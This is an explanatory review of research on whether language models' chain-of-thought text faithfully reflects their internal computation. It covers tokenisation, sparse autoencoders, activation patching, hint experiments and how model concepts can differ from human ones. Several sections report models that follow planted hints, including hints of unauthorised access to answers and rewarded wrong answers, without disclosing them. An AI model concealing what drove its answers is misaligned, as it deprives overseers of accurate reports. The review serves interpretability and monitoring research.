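# Faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning when a model's concepts differ from human concepts

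## How a language model reasons in text and in activations

A large language model can write out reasoning steps before it gives an answer, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. People read chains of thought to check a model's work and to watch for signs of misconduct, and both uses assume that the text is fairly faithful. But the underlying process is arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody designed those numbers to stand for things that people have words for. The process may therefore not use human concepts, so it is unclear whether an explanation in human concepts can describe it accurately.

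### From text to numbers and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then revise one after another. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation.

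A layer has two parts. Attention lets each position in the text read from the activations at earlier positions, but not later ones. A multilayer perceptron then processes each position by itself. After the last layer, a final step turns the activation at the end of the text into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. This run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To get the next token, the software appends the new one to the input and runs the network again, so a page of reasoning takes hundreds of passes.

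Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as a recursion. If S₀ is the user's input and M is the model, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where ⊕ means appending. The only thing that one call of M hands to the next is the sequence S. Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board in each interval. Whatever this person wants to keep has to go on the board.

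A language model keeps some activations in memory between passes. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes this store, the key-value cache, which holds the numbers that attention needs from all past tokens at every layer. Each pass then has to compute these numbers only for the newest token, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The model could recompute every cached number from the tokens alone, so the cache saves work but adds no information, as Levy and colleagues point out. An experimenter can therefore stop a model, edit its chain of thought and start it again. The restarted model cannot distinguish the edited text from its own, as the Canadian institute Amii explains in *Unreliable narrators* (2026).

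The text does not show everything the model computes. Attention reads activations at earlier positions, which can hold information that no token expresses. But within and across positions, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token. A short calculation need not appear in the text, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought somewhere.

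All of this describes the standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Some newer designs feed activations, or blends of several tokens, back in as input. This allows latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning carried in activations instead of written tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) lists several such designs. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded to worries about the company's Astra model by saying that the computation in its present frontier models has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, those models have little capacity for long loops of unwritten reasoning.

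### Prompted and trained chains of thought

Researchers first had models write intermediate steps to improve their performance on tasks they handle badly in a single pass. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", and found large improvements on tasks from long addition to executing computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without further training by placing eight worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included written steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. The method helped only models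 of around 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training); smaller models wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" brought out much the same behaviour without examples.

In one control, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra forward passes without any content. In another, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than no chain at all, so the steps seem to help because of what they contain and because they come before the answer. The group also read 50 chains that had led to correct answers and found 48 of them logically sound. A sound chain can still be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the answer in some other way. Wei and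 colleagues left open what computation supports the answer.

Reasoning models, which developers began to release in 2024, write chains of thought because reinforcement learning has trained them to. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives an unusually plain account of the method. For each question, an experimental model called R1-Zero produced 16 outputs. A program checked the final answers and gave a reward for a correct one, plus a reward for placing the reasoning between the required markers. The training algorithm then compared each output with the rest of its group,

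A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is the reward of output i, and made outputs with a positive A_i more probable. Nobody graded the reasoning. Over the course of training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew much longer. They also became awkward to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese within one response. For the later model, R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the chains more readable and performance slightly worse.

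Training shapes the two kinds of chain differently. According to Korbak and colleagues, a prompted chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Reinforcement learning on final answers instead treats the chain much as it treats activations, shaping it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. In practice, the reward is not always limited to the answer. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1 covered the reasoning as well as the reply. A token still differs from an activation because sampling picks one discrete token, so training cannot adjust that token in small steps to suit the next pass, as it can with the numbers inside a pass.

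Neither procedure rewards an accurate description of the model's own computation. If trained chains are still readable, the usual explanation is the natural-language prior, which is the tendency of a model trained on human text to use words with the meanings people give them. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chains less than the earlier training on human text, and warn that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training.

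### Features and sparse autoencoders

Activations come with no such prior, and a single neuron, meaning one number in the list, doesn't necessarily track one property of the text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They favour an explanation called superposition, in which a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works fairly well as long as few of the properties occur together.

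Researchers look for features in a model's activations. A feature is a pattern, often a direction, that stands for some property of the input or of the computation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If an activation extends far along it, the model is representing the input at that layer as strongly involving fur. Researchers also use the term more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to directions in general, to the outputs of one particular tool, and to the nodes of a circuit diagram.

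That tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. For an activation x it seeks an approximation

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

in which b is a constant, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how active that feature is. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the reconstruction and also for the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty drives most of the fᵢ to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on a version with 4,096 features. A person (or another model) then looks at the passages on which a feature is active and gives it a name. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reached similar results independently, and by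 mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Human concepts enter this procedure only at the naming stage. A feature that people can name is some evidence that the model draws a distinction we also draw, but one that nobody can name is harder to interpret because the autoencoder may be at fault. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) cite an earlier finding that about 70% of features differ between two autoencoders trained on the same model and data from different random starting points. They also show that the standard measure of quality can overstate how well an autoencoder works, since a single dominant direction may account for nearly all the variation in a model's activations. When they set that direction aside, their own standard autoencoders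 left between 12% and 33% of the remaining variation unexplained. That unexplained variation could include some of what the model computes with.

### Removing and swapping activations

A model may not use a feature that researchers find in its activations, so they intervene on the activations to test whether it does. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means setting an activation to zero, or to its average value, and seeing whether the output changes. Ablation can remove other information along with the feature being tested. For example, the activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry the information that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and zeroing them may destroy all of this at once.

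Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a version in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark, because the prompts differ only in the landmark. Repeating the swap at other layers and positions shows where that information is.

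Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary, and an activation can pass one test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of backup components, which are inactive until another component fails and then replace much of its effect. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A weak effect from a swap is therefore poor evidence that the component was not contributing.

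In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found a group of active features that they labelled "Texas". When they suppressed that group and activated "California" features from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". So the model had taken an intermediate step that it never wrote down, and in this case the step has an ordinary English name. This case may not be typical, because the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

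### Carrying the one

Suppose a model adds 36 and 59, gives 95, and explains that it added 6 and 9, wrote down the 5 and carried the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case like this, in which the activations instead appeared to estimate the size of the sum along one path and determine its last digit along another. Schools have no term for that combination. Such a model raises two separate questions that are easy to confuse.

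Whether a model has human concepts is a separate question from whether its text accurately reports its process. When a model adds two numbers, some feature in its activations may correspond to carrying, or it may compute with categories that no arithmetic lesson teaches. A model that has a feature for carrying could leave it unused on a particular sum and still write "carry the one" because that is what people write. It would then misreport its process despite sharing our concept. A model with an unfamiliar procedure could still describe it well enough in plain words, by writing that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

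The timing of the sentence also matters. An explanation written after the answer played no part in producing that answer, so it can only be a report. If the model writes "carry the one" partway through a long addition, later passes take those words as input, so the words may be part of the calculation.

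## What makes a chain of thought faithful, and what behavioural tests find

### Faithfulness and neighbouring properties

The idea that a faithful explanation accurately describes how a model reached its answer is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Training a model to imitate human-written explanations will probably make its explanations plausible, but nothing in that training ties them to how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that misrepresents how the model reached it.

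Readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they do not know the process it is supposed to match. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject measuring faithfulness by human ratings of quality or by comparison with answers that people have marked as correct. Both methods reward a model for appearing to reason as people expect. This matters more if a model's concepts differ from ours, because readers could rate a false account of a familiar procedure above an accurate account of a strange one.

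Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning process and loses information, so there will always be some input on which the two diverge. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input. They add that nobody knows which of a model's decisions correspond to human-readable concepts, so we can't assume that the approximation error is small.

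Completeness is the degree to which an explanation mentions every factor that influenced the answer. An explanation can be accurate in everything it mentions and still leave out many of these factors. Legibility is whether a reader can understand the text. Anthropic treats legibility and faithfulness as separate requirements on a chain of thought, and doubts that English words can convey every nuance of a neural network's decision. R1-Zero's chains of thought mixed English and Chinese, which made them hard to read but not necessarily inaccurate.

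In a test called forward simulation, a person tries to predict a model's answer from the input and an explanation, without seeing the model. Success at a practical task like this is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that explains each prediction by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

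### A model biased towards (A)

*Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, 2023) reports experiments in which models saw several worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then had to answer a new question where (A) was wrong. They often chose (A) anyway. In their chains of thought, they argued for (A) from the content of the question, sometimes by exploiting an ambiguity in it, and did not mention the pattern in the examples. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks.

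Someone who read one of these chains without its last line would correctly predict the answer (A), because the text supports (A). The chain is legible and plausible, and it helps the reader predict the answer, but it is not faithful, because the pattern in the examples led the model to choose (A) and the text gives other reasons.

The defect appears when the reader uses the chain to predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. If the model chose an option for the stated reasons, it should choose the same option after an experimenter moves it to position (C) or shuffles the options in the examples. A model following the pattern would tend not to. So a chain that predicts the answer to the original question may fail to predict the answers to altered versions. Turpin describes checks on new inputs as the most general way to evaluate faithfulness, but they are laborious because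 somebody has to work out what each explanation implies for each new input. Planting a known bias is a test that takes less work. A faithful chain has to pass it, but passing does not prove that a chain is faithful.

Turpin separates the reasons given in a chain from the reasons why the model produced that chain, and readers see only the reasons given. The text may still have helped produce the answer. In many of the biased runs, the argument was normal until near the end, where a mistake or a caveat tipped it towards (A). *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats the result as refuting a simple causal picture in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The refutation is approximate, because the bias changed the arguments as well as the answers, so part of its influence may have passed through the text without being mentioned there.

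### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), tested whether the text contributes to the answer at all. They sampled 100 chains from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. In the truncation test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. If that answer already matched the full chain's answer, the remaining text was probably post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled.

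Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into chains of thought. In one question, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. The researchers then had another model change 24% to 20% in one sentence, and let the first model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case its answer clearly depended on the text.

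How much the model's answer depended on its chain of thought varied by task. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied less on the chain as the sums became easier. A model needs the written steps less when it can already answer the question. Giving the model dots in place of the chain did not help, as Wei and colleagues had found earlier. Paraphrasing the chains hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

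These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. A post hoc explanation could happen to describe the process correctly, and an argument that leads to the answer could omit whatever steered the argument. If an experimenter inserted a mistake into one of the biased arguments for (A), the answer might well change, and the chain would do well on this test while misleading its reader. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real process and check the text against it.

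### Hints that reasoning models did not mention

Reasoning models are trained to use their chains of thought, which might make them better at reporting their reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, invented metadata containing the answer, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers checked that the models used the hints, then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them.

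When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems raised Claude's rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

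Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers if they matched the hint. The models learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In one published example, the model switches from the factually correct option to the hinted one in its chain of thought without justifying the change. The questions in these experiments were easy enough that the models could use a hint without written reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks might make models write out more of their true reasoning.

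Hints are artificial, and Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful chains without planting any. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another, and separately asked the same question with the two reversed. Sometimes a model gave the same yes or no to both questions, with a reasonable-looking argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and if a model shows the same bias across many such pairs, something other than the stated comparisons is probably driving its answers. Turpin notes that a planted bias has the advantage of letting researchers separate a systematic influence from random variation between samples.

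In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues draw on the same work for cases of silent correction. In their example, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the correct value must have come from computation that the text does not show. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that some models made nonsensical leaps on hard competition problems and still reached the right solution.

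### Hint tests on newer models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. Models changed their answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and a judge model found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

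Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged a claim of unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had chosen the option themselves in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Young also ran a rougher keyword search, which found hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore miss many influences that appear in the chain.

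Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports much lower rates for 11 models, several of them closed. The models mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials overall, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. But Mehta counted every trial that contained a hint, whether or not the model followed it. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer to what GDP stands for. The model ignored the tag and answered correctly, and Mehta recorded the hint as unreported. Models chose the hinted option in only about 22% of trials in the main experiment, so most of the omissions are not evidence that a chain of thought left out a cause of the answer.

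When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of cases. The question suggests an answer, so this doesn't show that they had deliberately withheld the hint. In another condition, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

DeepSeek R1 appears in all three studies, and the results for it show how much depends on the method.

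| Study | Runs counted | What counted as acknowledgement | Rate for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | R1 used the hint | The chain mentions the hint | 39% |
| Young, single judge | The answer changed to the hinted option | A judge model finds that the chain relies on the hint | 74.8% |
| Young, keywords and panel | The answer changed to the hinted option | A keyword match or, failing that, a majority of three judge models | 94.8% |
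| Mehta | Every run with a hint | A keyword match | 32.3% |

Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The two rates in Young's study differ by 20 percentage points, even though they come from the same chains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, a thesis that develops several such measures, describes them all as proxies that make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions depending on the task and the model. No single percentage can measure how faithful a model is. Comparisons within one study are safer, and every study so far has found some models or hints for which acknowledgement is common and others for which it is often missing.

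*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) reports a more careful version of the test on 11 models from six families. Each model was given 60 questions that it could usually answer unaided. The experiment measured how often the model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option when there was no hint. With simple hints, the difference was positive for all 11 models, including 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of the reasoning of models such as GPT-5.5, and the summary may leave out some mentions of hints. Even so, the unreported use of hints did not end with the models of 2025.

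### What an omission proves

Researchers disagree about whether a chain that leaves out a hint is unfaithful or merely incomplete. Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on that reasoning, and the chain discloses all the relevant causes. The chain need not describe every internal operation, but it fails if it omits a decisive hint. The soundness requirement is harder to defend, because a model that reasons badly and reports its bad reasoning exactly would count as unfaithful, even though someone looking for the error would need that report.

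Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A transformer spreads its computation over many layers and positions, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. The account may omit the hint and still be right about other parts of the process. They first reproduced the standard result with three small models, whose chains omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Among other tests, they then replaced those same chains with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So the text often contributed to the answer even when it did not mention the hint.

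To find out how much of the hint's influence went through the text, they compared different combinations of question and chain. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the chain the model wrote for x, and c_h the chain it wrote for x_h, which does not mention the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

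indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is how much the hint changes the answer when the chain stays the same, and the indirect effect is how much the altered chain changes the answer when the hint is removed. For hints from a professor, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every small model and task. The chains carried the hint's influence to the answer without mentioning its source.

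This shows that these chains affect the answer, but not that they are faithful. An argument for (A) can raise the probability of (A) and still conceal why the model began to argue for (A). *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information could nudge the choices a model makes as it writes, producing a chain that still looks plausible to someone checking it for logical gaps. This kind of nudging should produce a sizeable indirect effect.

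Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 samples for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of them mention it, the chance is

faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one small model, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. They take the steady rise as a sign that the chains were incomplete and not unfaithful. But the measure can never fall as k increases, whatever the cause. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give a value of about 0.89, and a person who reads one chain would still miss the hint 87% of the time. For metadata, and for a hint that marked the correct options with black squares, extra samples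 made little difference in the small models. The judge that detected mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although the comparison with other measures held up when they kept only chains with none of the hint's words in them.

It seems best to judge an omission by what it would lead a reader to expect. A chain that multiplies two numbers without explaining how the model recognised the digits is incomplete, but it does not mislead anyone about when the answer would change. If a chain defends an option on medical grounds when a metadata tag led the model to pick it, the reader will wrongly expect the same answer without the tag. Hint tests select exactly the cases where that expectation is wrong, so the omissions they find are failures of faithfulness about why the model chose one option over another. Zaman and Srivastava are right that these omissions do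 not show the rest of the text to be false, and a mention rate of 25% does not mean that a chain is 25% accurate.

### Clues too complex to use silently

A model can copy the answer from a metadata tag in one forward pass, so it has no need to write about the tag. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR tested what happens when a model cannot use a clue without reasoning in text. It gave two Claude models and one Qwen model hard mathematics problems that they had failed to solve in ten attempts, and required numerical answers to make guessing hard. The prompts included clues of varying difficulty, such as a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002.

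METR estimated how well each model could work out each clue without written reasoning, and classed a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model gave the correct answer no more than 1% of the time. It then applied two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires it either to acknowledge the clue or to show every major step of the reasoning in the chain. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. The chain fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation accurately.

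The models were unreliable under the strict standard, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that needed a chain of thought. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the chain, without the clue, and decide whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did nearly as well on simple clues that the models often failed to acknowledge in their chains. A chain can therefore help someone detect a known kind of misconduct even if it isn't faithful in the strict sense.

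The result depends on conditions that METR set up on purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt to make models use them. The prompt may also have made the models more open about using the clues. METR also left out clues that a model could not reliably work out even with a chain of thought.

Dhoot's experiment supports the main finding without a prompt of that kind. When a hint required a calculation, all 11 models silently followed it at a rate within 5 percentage points of the baseline, and models that did follow the hint wrote the calculation out. Some models may have been unable to work out the hint, which would also keep the rate low. Models also differ in which calculations they need to write out. Without writing any steps, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is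 divided by 4, but most of the others could not. In general, models wrote out their work more often than they needed to. Dhoot suspects that training causes this, in which case different training could undo it.

All this fits Korbak and colleagues' conclusion that long series of dependent steps have to pass through the text, and also depends on people being able to read that text. METR acknowledges that a model's reasoning about a clue is not guaranteed to be intelligible, and Dhoot's tests do not cover a model that needs its chain of thought but writes it in a form outsiders cannot decode.

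### Causes that have no name

The hints in these experiments can all be described in ordinary words. Any model that can read "a Stanford professor" can write it, so a lack of words cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention most of the hints that influenced it. The low mention rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model's reasons are difficult to put into human words.

These tests could not detect reasons based on concepts that people lack. A researcher has to think of a cause before planting it, and has to specify what counts as a mention of it before a judge or a keyword list can score the chain. Even position, a concept people have, caused difficulty. Young's sixth kind of hint reordered the options so that the target was always in position (A), and it was left out of the comparison between hints partly because it added no words to the prompt for the keyword search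 to find.

Suppose a model sorts medical questions by a property of their wording that no human language has a term for, and that this sorting affects its answers. Nobody would write that property into a prompt, and no judge would look for it. The model's chain of thought could mention every planted hint, contain the nearest familiar reasons for everything else, and score 100% without mentioning the property.

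Researchers can use truncation tests and reversed questions without naming the cause in advance. If an answer stays the same when the whole chain is removed, or if the answers to a question and its reverse contradict each other systematically, something the model did not write down influenced its answers. But these tests cannot distinguish an unnamed category from an ordinary fact that the model used but did not write down. An answer that depends on the text does not rule out an unnamed category either, since the category may have determined what the model wrote.

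## How a model's concepts can differ from human concepts

Whether a model's category is foreign to people depends on what counts as a human concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" is a recent addition, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts about hunting that nobody understands today. A model's concept can become a human one if somebody learns it and finds a way to talk about it. Under this definition, an explanation in terms that only a few specialists know would still use human concepts, but it would be useless to most readers.

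Freiesleben also sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. First, the part must be active when the network processes an instance of the concept. Second, removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the output, which ablation and patching test. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and the network cannot add if that part is removed.

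Evidence from image classifiers suggests that networks learn some concepts that people use and some that they don't. For example, noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a photo of a panda as a gibbon. One explanation, which Freiesleben finds persuasive, is that classifiers use textures that people ignore but that predict the label well in ordinary images. Freiesleben speculates that most useful concepts are ones people do not use.

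A model's concepts can differ from human concepts in at least four ways. The model may represent a human concept in an unfamiliar form. It may draw the boundary of a category differently from people who use the same word. It may use a category that people have no word for. Or it may divide the world so differently that human concepts have no short definition in its terms.

### A familiar concept in an unfamiliar form

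OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts list moves such as D3 and E3 but never mention a board. The model still learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, 2026).

Researchers test whether the model keeps track of the board using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of the model's activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes for "black" and "white" were about 75% accurate at every layer. When the labels were changed to "mine" (the pieces of the player to move) and "yours" (the opponent's), accuracy rose from 91% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, and whether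 a move is legal depends only on which pieces belong to the player moving. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations for a square changed which moves the model predicted as legal. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same encoding in language models that play chess.

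An unfamiliar encoding does little harm to a verbal explanation as long as a short rule connects it to the familiar one. Most people picture an Othello board in black and white, but a model can instead encode each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. If a model with this encoding wrote that Black holds D3, the sentence would be accurate. The difference is more of a problem for researchers, who might have concluded from probes for black and white discs that the model tracks the board poorly.

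### The same word with a different boundary

People already disagree about exactly what shared words cover. After a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest might say two people were never married, while their friends would say they were. The word causes problems only when somebody relies on it in a disputed case like this.

Sparse autoencoders show precisely how a category can acquire odd boundaries. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for a word's first letter, mostly in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. In one autoencoder, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting is fairly harmless, because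 the narrower features together still cover the original category.

In feature absorption, a feature that seems to stand for a category is inactive on some members of it, because a more specific feature carries the information instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S" and was active on most such tokens, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter. This second feature's direction had a component along "starts with S" only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

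The cause is the penalty on feature activity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions s and h, each of length one, and the activation for the word "short" is

x = s + h.

An autoencoder with one feature for each direction reconstructs x exactly, with a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. An autoencoder with a single feature in the direction (s + h)/√2 also reconstructs x exactly, but with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged feature and turns "starts with S" off whenever the word is "short". Chanin and colleagues saw this happen with artificial data containing four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the learned version of the more general feature turned off whenever the specific one was present. Absorption appeared in every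 language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

The model could name the first letter of "short", and a linear probe could read the letter from its activations. So the gap came from the autoencoder, and the example doesn't show one in the model's own category. But a model's category could have similar gaps, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why they would be easy to miss. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, so someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one too. A correct definition is good evidence that a model understands a concept only if the model's possible errors are the ones people make. A model with other kinds of error could define "haiku" correctly and still misclassify poems that anyone who knew the definition would get right.

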